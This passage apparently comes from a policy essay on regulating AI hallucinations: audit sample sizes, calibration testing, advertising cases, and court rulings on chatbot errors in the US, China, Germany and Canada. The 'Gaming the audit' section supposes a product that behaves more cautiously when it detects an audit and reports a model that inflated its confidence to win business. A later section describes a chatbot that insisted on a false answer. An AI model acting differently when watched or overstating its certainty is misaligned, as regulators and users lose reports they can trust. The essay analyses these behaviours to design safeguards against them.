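A rule for AI developers would avoid part of New York's difficulty. The large developers are few and well known, and anyone can see whether a chatbot displays a notice. Deployers are harder to police, because an outsider can't see whether an insurer used a language model to write a letter. A law could require every company above a certain size to file either its test results or a signed explanation of why the duty doesn't apply in a central register, which New York lacks. A missing filing would then itself be a violation.

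### Three hundred thousand checks

Once a company publishes an error rate, the regulator has to check whether it is accurate. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. Healthcare Dive reported that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit. In 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with the company after concluding that its figures were probably inaccurate.

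Proving a very low error rate requires checking a very large number of outputs. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* randomly chosen outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough error-free checks to bring that chance down to 5%, which is about 3/*p* checks.

| Claim to be proved | Checks needed if none finds an error |
|---|---|
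| Below 1% | about 300 |
| Below 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| Below 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| Below 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | about 300,000 |

If each check took five minutes, 300,000 checks would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one full-time reviewer. If the reviewer found one severe error, the number of checks needed would rise to about 474,000. If the reviewer noticed only half of the severe errors, the number needed would double.

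Pieces had enough summaries to test its advertised limit on severe hallucinations. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that the company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. Under that limit, up to 54 of them would contain a severe hallucination.

A regulator needs far fewer checks to expose a large exaggeration than to prove that an error rate is low. Suppose a developer advertises a severe error rate of 1 in 100,000, but the true rate is 1 in 1,000. Then 3,000 checks would find at least one severe error 95% of the time, compared with 3% if the advertised rate were correct. Proving the advertised rate would take 100 times as many checks.

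The case against Workado shows how little testing it can take to check an accuracy claim. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that independent tests had put its accuracy on general-purpose text at 53%. A test on twenty texts would almost certainly have revealed the difference. A tool with 98% accuracy would get four or more wrong in fewer than one in a thousand such tests, while a tool with 53% accuracy would get about nine wrong on average.

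The FTC also didn't have to prove the true accuracy rate, because under US advertising law a company is expected to have evidence for a claim when it makes it. Under the final order, which Frankfurt Kurnit dates to August 2025, Workado may not advertise its detector's effectiveness without "competent and reliable evidence", which it must keep. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) cautions that the standards for such evidence are still developing.

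Pieces was treated more leniently. It paid no financial settlement, denied wrongdoing and maintained that its error rate was accurate. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that the company must either disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Clear definitions matter because a company can lower its rate of "severe" hallucinations by narrowing what counts as severe, without improving its summaries. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*, Pieces also agreed to make sure hospital staff know how far to rely on its products.

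Both cases used ordinary laws against deceptive advertising, which apply only to companies that advertise. A company can avoid such a case by never publishing an error rate. A duty to publish would remove that option, and the laws against deception could then help deter companies from publishing false figures.

### The verification tax

An accurate error rate doesn't show whether users can find the errors. If a law requires confidence signals, the regulator also has to test the signals. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) calculates how many answers an auditor must check to measure a model's calibration.

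The auditor has to decide how wide to make the bins that group answers by stated confidence. Wide bins can hide a problem, because overconfident and underconfident answers cancel out. Narrow bins contain so few answers that luck distorts the results. Wang proves that even the best compromise leaves an uncertainty that scales as

(*L* × *ε* / *m*)^(1/3).

Here *ε* is the model's error rate, *m* is the number of answers checked, and *L* measures how sharply the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. Because of the cube root, halving the uncertainty takes eight times as many checks, compared with four times as many for a simple error rate.

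Wang concludes that better models are harder to audit. The uncertainty in the formula shrinks as errors become rarer, but the auditor also needs a smaller margin of error. Knowing a model's calibration to within two percentage points is useful if the model is wrong 10% of the time, but almost useless if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. If the margin has to match the error rate, the number of checks grows as *L*/*ε*². The table sets *L* to 1 and ignores constants, so its figures are only rough.

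| Model's error rate | Checks for a fixed margin of 2 points | Checks for a margin equal to the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12,500 | 100 |
| 1% | 1,250 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 125 | 1,000,000 |

Wang applies the formula to two regulatory settings. For the first, an illustration of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, Wang assumes a 5% error rate, a margin of two points and ten demographic groups, the smallest with 5% of the population. Wang estimates that this would require 1.25 million labelled cases, while three public collections of chest X-rays contain about 707,000. For medical software regulated by the FDA, with a stricter margin, the estimate is 3.2 million. The EU's accuracy provisions set no such margin, so these figures are not legal requirements.

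Both estimates also look too high. In the EU example, each group needs 6,250 cases. A random sample of 125,000 people would include about that many from the smallest group and at least as many from every other group. Wang adds up ten separate samples of 125,000, but an auditor could use the same sample for all ten groups. That reduces the EU figure to 125,000 and the FDA figure to 400,000. Both are within the existing supply, so the work would be possible, though still expensive.

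The auditor needs even fewer samples if it chooses which confidence levels to check instead of taking answers as they come. Wang finds that the uncertainty then scales as the square root of *ε*/*m*. This cuts the EU figure to 25,000 even with separate samples for every group, though Wang notes that the infrastructure for such testing doesn't exist yet.

Using an AI to grade the answers saves work only if the AI has some independent way of checking whether they are correct. Wang proves this by imagining two situations in which a model gives the same answers with the same confidence, but the answers are mostly right in one and mostly wrong in the other. A grader that sees only the questions and answers can't distinguish the two situations.

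Users need discrimination more than calibration, but it is also hard to measure when errors are rare. In the earlier example, the flag caught 10 of the 20 errors in 1,000 outputs and had an AUROC of 0.70. A flag that catches half of all errors in the long run could easily catch 6 or 14 of those 20 by chance, which would put its measured AUROC anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80. Narrowing that range to 0.03 either way takes about 270 errors, which means checking more than 13,000 outputs. If the model's error rate fell to 0.2%, it would mean checking more than 130,000. If the law set a minimum AUROC of 0.70 and products were tested on 1,000 outputs, many would pass or fail by luck.

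### Making failure unprofitable

A regulator may be able to make selling a bad model unprofitable even if it can't be certain which models are bad. Suppose it wants to keep out models with an error rate of 5% or more. It charges developers $1 million to take a test of 60 random outputs, and grants a licence worth $20 million if all 60 are right. A model with a 5% error rate has a 4.6% chance of passing, so the test is worth about $920,000 to its developer. That is less than the fee, so the developer doesn't apply. A model with a 1% error rate has a 55% chance of passing, so the test is worth about $10.9 million to its developer.

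In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask which rules a regulator can enforce in this way using black-box testing, where it sees only a model's outputs. They want a scheme that deters every non-compliant provider and keeps every compliant one. They prove that, apart from a technical condition on borderline cases, such a scheme exists if and only if every random mixture of failing results also counts as failing.

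A limit on the error rate meets this condition. If the limit is 5%, a developer that switches at random between models with error rates of 6% and 8% has an overall error rate between 6% and 8%, so it still fails.

A developer can satisfy a calibration rule without improving its models. Suppose two models attach 80% confidence to every answer, but one is right 70% of the time and the other 90%. Each would fail a strict calibration test on its own. If the developer sends each question to one of them at random, with equal probability, 80% of the answers are right and the combined service passes. Users would get more useful information if the developer reported 70% confidence for the first model's answers and 90% for the second's.

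From the outside, the mixture looks exactly like an honest, calibrated model that is right 80% of the time, so the regulator can't reject the mixture without also rejecting the honest model.

Singh and colleagues warn that checklists usually break the condition too. Suppose a model must have an error rate below 10% on both general and contract questions. One model has error rates of 2% and 16%, and another has 16% and 2%. Each fails one test, but a system that chooses between them at random with equal probability has an error rate of 9% on both and passes. Limiting the average of the two rates would avoid this problem, because mixing can't lower that average, but it would hide a model's weak tasks.

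In this example the mixture does no obvious harm, since its users get the same 9% error rate as users of an honest model at that level. A developer that could tell the two kinds of question apart would do better to send each kind to the model that is stronger on it. The result concerns rules with a pass mark, and it doesn't rule out requiring developers to publish results for every task and leaving buyers to judge them.

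The scheme also assumes that developers know how good their models are and care only about the average payoff. In the licence example, a small company with an excellent model would still have a 45% chance of losing its $1 million, and might reasonably stay away.

### Gaming the audit

A developer can also do well in an audit by choosing tasks that suit its model. The FTC alleged, for example, that Workado had trained or tuned its tool's model only for academic text, so the choice of tasks could greatly affect how well the tool did.

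New York's rules similarly let employers pool their data with other employers that use the same software, so an audit can rest largely on other companies' applicants. Employers may also omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and the reports in *Null Compliance* left out 20% of impact ratios for this reason. A regulator can limit such choices by drawing the test cases from the product's actual use.

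Even a fair test goes out of date when the developer changes the model. Wang estimates how long a calibration test stays valid by dividing the acceptable margin by how fast calibration drifts. With a margin of two points and a drift of half a point a month, the result lasts four months. Wang's examples range from months in medicine to hours in financial trading. Testing each major release may therefore not be enough. The regulator should also check that customers get the version the auditor tested.

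Confidence scores are especially easy to tune. A developer that has seen the test questions can adjust the scores until they match the model's accuracy on those questions, though they may be wrong on others. A product could also behave more cautiously when it detects an audit. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests in a similar way, with software that cleaned up its diesel cars' exhaust only during a test.

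This may happen without the developer planning it. In the Confidence Game, a model inflated its confidence when doing so won it business, so an audit that doesn't reward inflated confidence might not detect it. Auditors can guard against all three problems by using ordinary customer accounts, asking new questions and hiding them among everyday requests.

### Paperwork or information

The economist Roland Fryer is more sceptical of disclosure duties, as he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2026. In the words of a summary on the website aritang, current AI rules "generate paperwork but zero information revelation". The summary criticises Illinois's disclosure law, New York State's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act for putting the same burden on safe and risky companies. It also reports Fryer's claim that employers in Illinois are dropping hiring algorithms that had outperformed human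 judgement, because they fear being sued.

New York City's experience partly supports this. Most employers in the sample revealed nothing, and one told the researchers that it avoided such tools for jobs in the city to comply with the law. General notices support the criticism more strongly, since good and bad products carry the same text. But "zero" is too strong. One employer's audit reported impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer later took the audit down, but outsiders had already saved a copy. The comptroller's staff could find 17 potential problems only because employers had to publish their audits. Illinois's law took effect only in January 2026, and Cunningham and Witt report that the state has postponed its detailed rules on notices.

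Fryer proposes letting companies choose between two tracks. A company can let a certified auditor inspect it in return for lighter rules, or it can disclose nothing and pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose a safe developer would cause $3 million of harm a year and a risky one $20 million. The audit track would cost the safe developer $1 million and the risky one $30 million, because its auditor would find so much to fix. The safe developer chooses the audit and the risky one chooses liability, so each reveals which kind it is.

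Hallucinations could easily undermine this scheme, because people don't claim damages for errors they never notice. If only a tenth of the harm is noticed, liability costs the safe developer $300,000 and the risky one $2 million. Both then choose liability, and the regulator can't tell from their choices which is riskier. The proposal therefore suits errors that eventually surface, such as a failed payment, better than subtle mistakes in an AI-written summary. According to the proposal's summary, some companies, especially start-ups, also don't know how risky they are.

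### Auditors, samples and incident reports

Outside audits need protection from the companies that pay for them. *Null Compliance* cites research that found both companies and their auditors reporting false pollution data. In one of the studies, Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI regulator could copy all three measures.

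Randomly sampling real outputs would address both the choice of test tasks and changes to the model. Suppose a regulator draws 3,000 outputs a year from a product with a 2% error rate and pays experts $10 to check each one. For $30,000, it could estimate the error rate to within half a percentage point. The sample would contain about 60 errors, enough to measure the AUROC of a flag like the one above to within about 0.06. That is precise enough to identify a flag that does no better than chance, but not to distinguish 0.68 from 0.70. The outputs may contain medical or other private information, so the experts might have to work inside the company under confidentiality rules.

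Incident reports cost less, but they cover only the errors that somebody notices. Suppose two products each make 1,000 errors, and users notice and report 500 of the first product's errors but only 50 of the second's. A regulator that ranked products by the number of reports would penalise the one whose errors were easier to detect. The reports would be more useful for deciding which tasks to sample next, such as a kind of prescription or contract that often appears in them.

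## Liability for undetected errors

Liability lets people harmed by an error claim their losses from the company responsible, so it doesn't depend on a regulator finding errors by sampling outputs. If the developer in the 1,000-output example had to pay $100 for each undetected error, it would owe $2,000 for the 20 errors. A flag that led users to catch 10 of them would save $1,000, which would give the developer a reason to provide one even without a disclosure law. But courts disagree about when a company is responsible for a hallucination, and a warning to users has sometimes helped the company's defence.

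### Walters v. OpenAI

The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

Cason wrote that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it sometimes gives inaccurate information, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). A more specific clue was that ChatGPT first said it couldn't open the link to the lawsuit, and gave the false summary only after further requests, the ABA Journal reported. Riehl found within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and never published it.

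The warnings helped OpenAI in two ways. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) explains that under Georgia law, a statement can be defamatory only if readers could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts. Cason found that a reader in Riehl's position, who had seen the warnings and knew that ChatGPT made things up, wouldn't have believed the accusation without checking it. She also counted the warnings among OpenAI's efforts to prevent harm, which made it harder for Walters to prove fault.

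Walters argued that releasing a model known to hallucinate was negligent in itself. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable however careful it was. Walters had no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, and he admitted suffering no actual damages. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes the three grounds as independent, so OpenAI would have won even if Cason had ignored the notices.

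In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that if disclaimers are enough to defeat such claims, suing over hallucinations is pointless. The case doesn't settle whether disclaimers are enough, because Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. He was on the foundation's board and knew that the lawsuit was newer than the model's information. A stranger who had seen only the warnings would have had less reason to doubt the accusation.

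### Courts in China, Germany and Canada

In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a Chinese chatbot about a college in Yunnan, and it described a campus that didn't exist. When he objected, it insisted it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong, and suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. It admitted the mistake only after he gave it information from the college's website. Liang then sued the developer in that court for 9,999 yuan, according to the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报 (2026).

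The court dismissed Liang's claim in January 2026. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* explains that the court held that a chatbot can't make promises on its developer's behalf, that the developer was liable only if it was at fault, and that Liang had shown no actual harm. According to a later report in 浙江法治报, the court judged fault by whether the developer had met its duties to tell users conspicuously about the chatbot's limitations and to use the industry's usual methods to make answers reliable. The developer had met both duties, and because both were required, the notice alone would not have been enough for its defence.

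A court ordered Baidu, another Chinese company, to apologise after its AI falsely stated that a lawyer had been convicted of a crime, according to the OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026). Chinese courts can hold users responsible too. MLex's *Beijing court rejects AI defense in defamation case* (2026) describes a man who shared a defamatory AI-generated video and couldn't excuse himself by blaming the AI.

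German courts have been stricter with AI companies. In January 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publisher and the word "scam". The AI Overview, a summary above the search results, answered yes and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. The page labelled the summary as AI-generated and linked passages to sources, but the first source listed didn't mention the publisher.

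Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), rejected this in May, holding that a company remains responsible for a false statement even if readers could disprove it by further research. The overview read as a complete answer and had no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The court added that the overview would be much less useful if users had to check every link. Google could have compared the overview with its sources, but hadn't done so even after the publisher complained.

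The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management.

Hamburg's regional court issued a similar order (LG Hamburg, 2025) after Grok posted on X that the campaign group Campact got a large share of its money from the federal government. Grok's operator offered no evidence for this claim. The court ruled that readers would take the post as fact even though an AI had written it, especially since Grok described its statements as fact-based. A company that advertises its model's accuracy may therefore find it harder to argue that users should have doubted an answer.

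The German cases differ from Walters's partly because the claimants asked the courts to stop a false statement, while Walters asked for money. German law doesn't require proof of fault for such an order.

Deployers can be liable too. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterward. The airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026). In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from "a static page or a chatbot" (quoted by GZERO Media). The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the website against another.

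### Whether a required notice would shield developers

A law requiring a notice on every screen could make it harder to sue. In Georgia, a developer could argue that every user had received the same warnings as Riehl. In Munich, the notice would have supplied the hint of unreliability that the overview lacked, although the court had other reasons for its decision. The US federal law on cigarette warnings had a similar effect. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that it barred claims that tobacco companies' later advertising should have warned smokers more clearly.

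The person harmed by a model's error may never see a general notice that the model can be wrong. Suppose 1,000 people read a false accusation above such a notice and 300 believe it. A court might decide that no reasonable reader would have believed the accusation, but 300 people would still think less of the victim.

AEI, a US think tank, points out that the result in Walters encourages companies to disclose their products' problems. This is a fair argument for giving warnings some weight, because if courts treated them only as proof that the developer knew its model made mistakes, developers would have reason to stop warning people.

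Courts could resolve this by giving more weight to specific warnings than to general ones. ChatGPT's statement that it couldn't open the link gave Riehl a good reason to doubt that summary. The terms of service applied equally to every correct answer, so they didn't help him identify the wrong one. Legislators who require a general notice, as New York's vetoed bill would have done, could also specify that displaying it is no defence.

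### Developer or operator

Who should pay for harm depends on who can prevent it most cheaply. De Chiara and colleagues model a professional, such as an engineer, who uses AI to decide whether to go ahead with a project that could hurt other people. With probability *p*, the AI is reliable and its advice is right. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its advice is right half the time. The advice is therefore right with probability (1 + *p*)/2, or 90% of the time when *p* is 0.8. The professional can pay to check for hallucinations, but may miss one. The developer can pay to raise *p*, but buyers can't see how much it has spent.

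De Chiara and colleagues find that if the professional is liable, he has the right incentives to check and to decide when to go ahead. But the developer has no reason to spend money on accuracy that buyers can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the professional has less reason to check because someone else will pay for the harm.

They also consider making the developer liable only if the professional has also checked for errors. The running example can illustrate all three rules. Suppose the developer could halve the number of errors for $400. The flag would then mark 50 outputs, 5 of them wrong. As before, each check costs $5 and each undetected error costs $100.

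| Who pays for undetected errors | Spent on accuracy | Spent on checks | Lost to errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | $0 | $500 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| The developer | $400 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,400 |
| The developer, unless the user ignored a flag | $400 | $250 | $500 | $1,150 |

Full developer liability gives users less reason to act on a flag that warns of a possible error, because they would be compensated for any loss. It also gives developers a reason to flag errors only if users then check the flagged outputs. Most users would still check some outputs, since compensation is slow and professionals have reputations to protect. Making liability depend on whether the user checked would give both sides a reason to be careful, but a court would need proof of whether the user had done so.

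De Chiara and colleagues find that the case for developer liability gets stronger as AI improves, because checking matters less. In their model, better technology can also make people stop checking while it is still worthwhile, and the developer can have a reason to invest less in accuracy when people are better at finding errors.

Liability should probably depend on whether the user can check the model's output. A law firm can check a contract summary and should probably remain responsible for it. Most people who ask a chatbot about medicine can't judge the answer, so making the developer liable would do little to discourage useful checking.

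### From liability to staged release

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) examines developers that ignore the harm their AI does to other people. It finds that liability alone would solve the problem if developers could always pay for the harm. Because companies can go bankrupt, the paper recommends also requiring developers to test a new system on a small group of users. It finds that this combination comes close to the best possible outcome.

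Suppose releasing a system would earn its developer $50 million but carry a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so a developer that could pay in full wouldn't release it. A developer with only $200 million in assets would expect to pay $20 million, so it would release the system.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reached a different conclusion in a later version of the paper because they assumed that developers may be more optimistic than the rest of society. If the developer in the example thinks the chance of harm is 1%, it expects to pay only $10 million and releases the system, even if it could afford the full $1 billion. Charging ten times the harm would stop this developer, but it would also stop one whose system really has a 1% risk and is worth releasing. The regulator can't set the right charge because it doesn't know what each developer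 believes.

They therefore recommend that the regulator decide whether a system can go straight on sale or must first go to a limited number of users. The regulator would then use the trial results to decide whether to allow a full release or withdraw the system. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a voluntary example.

Their model concerns large, uncertain risks to society, so it applies only loosely to everyday hallucinations. A developer soon learns how often its AI system misreads contracts, which leaves less room for honest disagreement about the risk. But a staged release could also test a confidence signal on real work.

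### Errors that never reach court

Like Fryer's two-track proposal, liability works badly when people don't notice errors. If the victims of only 2 of the 20 errors find out, the flag saves the developer $100 in damages instead of $1,000.

The developer would also have a reason to keep past errors hidden. If it told customers that last month's contract summaries had overlooked amendments, it could face 20 claims instead of 2. Courts could multiply damages by ten to make up for the missing claims, but they would need to know what share of errors goes unnoticed, which varies by task.

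Some errors cost each person too little to sue over. If a million people each lose $2, the total harm is $2 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer to recover $2. A group lawsuit is difficult when each person received a different wrong answer.

Other claims fail for lack of proof. A patient who took the wrong dose has to show what the chatbot said, that she relied on it, and that a correct answer would have prevented the injury. She may not be able to reproduce the answer, because chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. In the Munich case, Google didn't accept that the disputed overviews had appeared, and its search page later showed different text. The publisher could prove its case because someone had emailed copies of the overviews, but most users don't keep such records.

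Even a successful claimant may not be paid if the company is small and uninsured. Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from their corporate policies.

A detectability duty could supply much of the missing evidence. If developers had to keep each output and its confidence score for a set period, a court could see what the user saw. Suppose the record showed that the model gave the accusation against Walters a 30% chance of being true, but the screen presented it as fact. That would be much stronger evidence of fault than knowing that models hallucinate in general. Published results for competing models would also help a claimant show what a careful developer could have achieved, which Walters failed to do.

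Such records would contain private conversations, so the law would have to limit who could see them. It would also have to require developers to record the scores, because they might otherwise avoid doing so for fear that claimants would use the scores in court.

### Strict liability in New Jersey and the EU

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, introduced on 5 October 2026, would expressly allow product liability claims over chatbots, according to *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). It would also impose content and privacy requirements on chatbot providers. The bill's supporters say it is based on a model bill from EPIC and two other advocacy groups. An Assembly committee approved it on 19 October and sent it to the Appropriations Committee.

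The Hangzhou court, by contrast, treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product. According to Sixth Tone, the court was concerned that strict liability could hinder innovation.

Even under strict liability, people harmed by hallucinations would face several obstacles. Claimants normally have to show that a product was defective, and one wrong answer may not make a model defective if it is right 98% of the time. US product liability law also covers injuries and damaged property more readily than purely financial losses. Someone who lost money because of a bad contract summary might have no claim, depending on the bill's final wording.

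The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers AI systems placed on the market after 9 December 2026, has a similar limit. People can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial losses. The directive does more to help them prove their case, though, because a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.

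### Protection for accurate signals

A law could combine liability with disclosure by protecting developers from claims over errors they flagged. On its own, this rule would fail in the same way as Proposition 65, because a developer could avoid all liability by flagging every output.

The law could therefore protect only developers whose flags are informative. For example, it could require flagged outputs to be at least five times as likely to be wrong as unflagged ones. In the running example, the accurate flag would pass with a ratio of nine, and the excessive flag, which marked 500 outputs, would fail with a ratio of three. A regulator could enforce this at a reasonable cost by testing a random sample of 3,000 outputs. The accurate flag would fail by chance in only about one in 100 such tests, and the excessive flag would pass in about one in 25.

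The protection shouldn't cover errors in unflagged outputs. If it did, a developer that had passed the test would have no financial reason to keep improving its model or flag. It also shouldn't cover claims by people who never saw the flag, such as the lawyer whom Baidu's AI described as a criminal.

Developers could instead back their confidence scores with money, much like the warranties that Grossman proposed. Suppose a developer labels an answer 99% certain and promises to pay $100 if it is wrong. The promise costs an average of $1 per answer if the label is accurate, but $10 if such answers are right only 90% of the time. Overstating confidence therefore costs the developer more, even if no one audits the scores.

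Microsoft has made a comparable promise about copyright, offering to protect paying customers who are sued over material its AI generates. De Chiara and colleagues use a model to suggest that this can attract customers and also commit Microsoft to preventing infringements. A similar promise about accuracy would need limits, or people could make money by searching for questions that the model gets wrong. Paying only for proven losses would prevent this. Developers could offer this promise most easily for court citations and account totals, where both sides can agree whether the answer was wrong.
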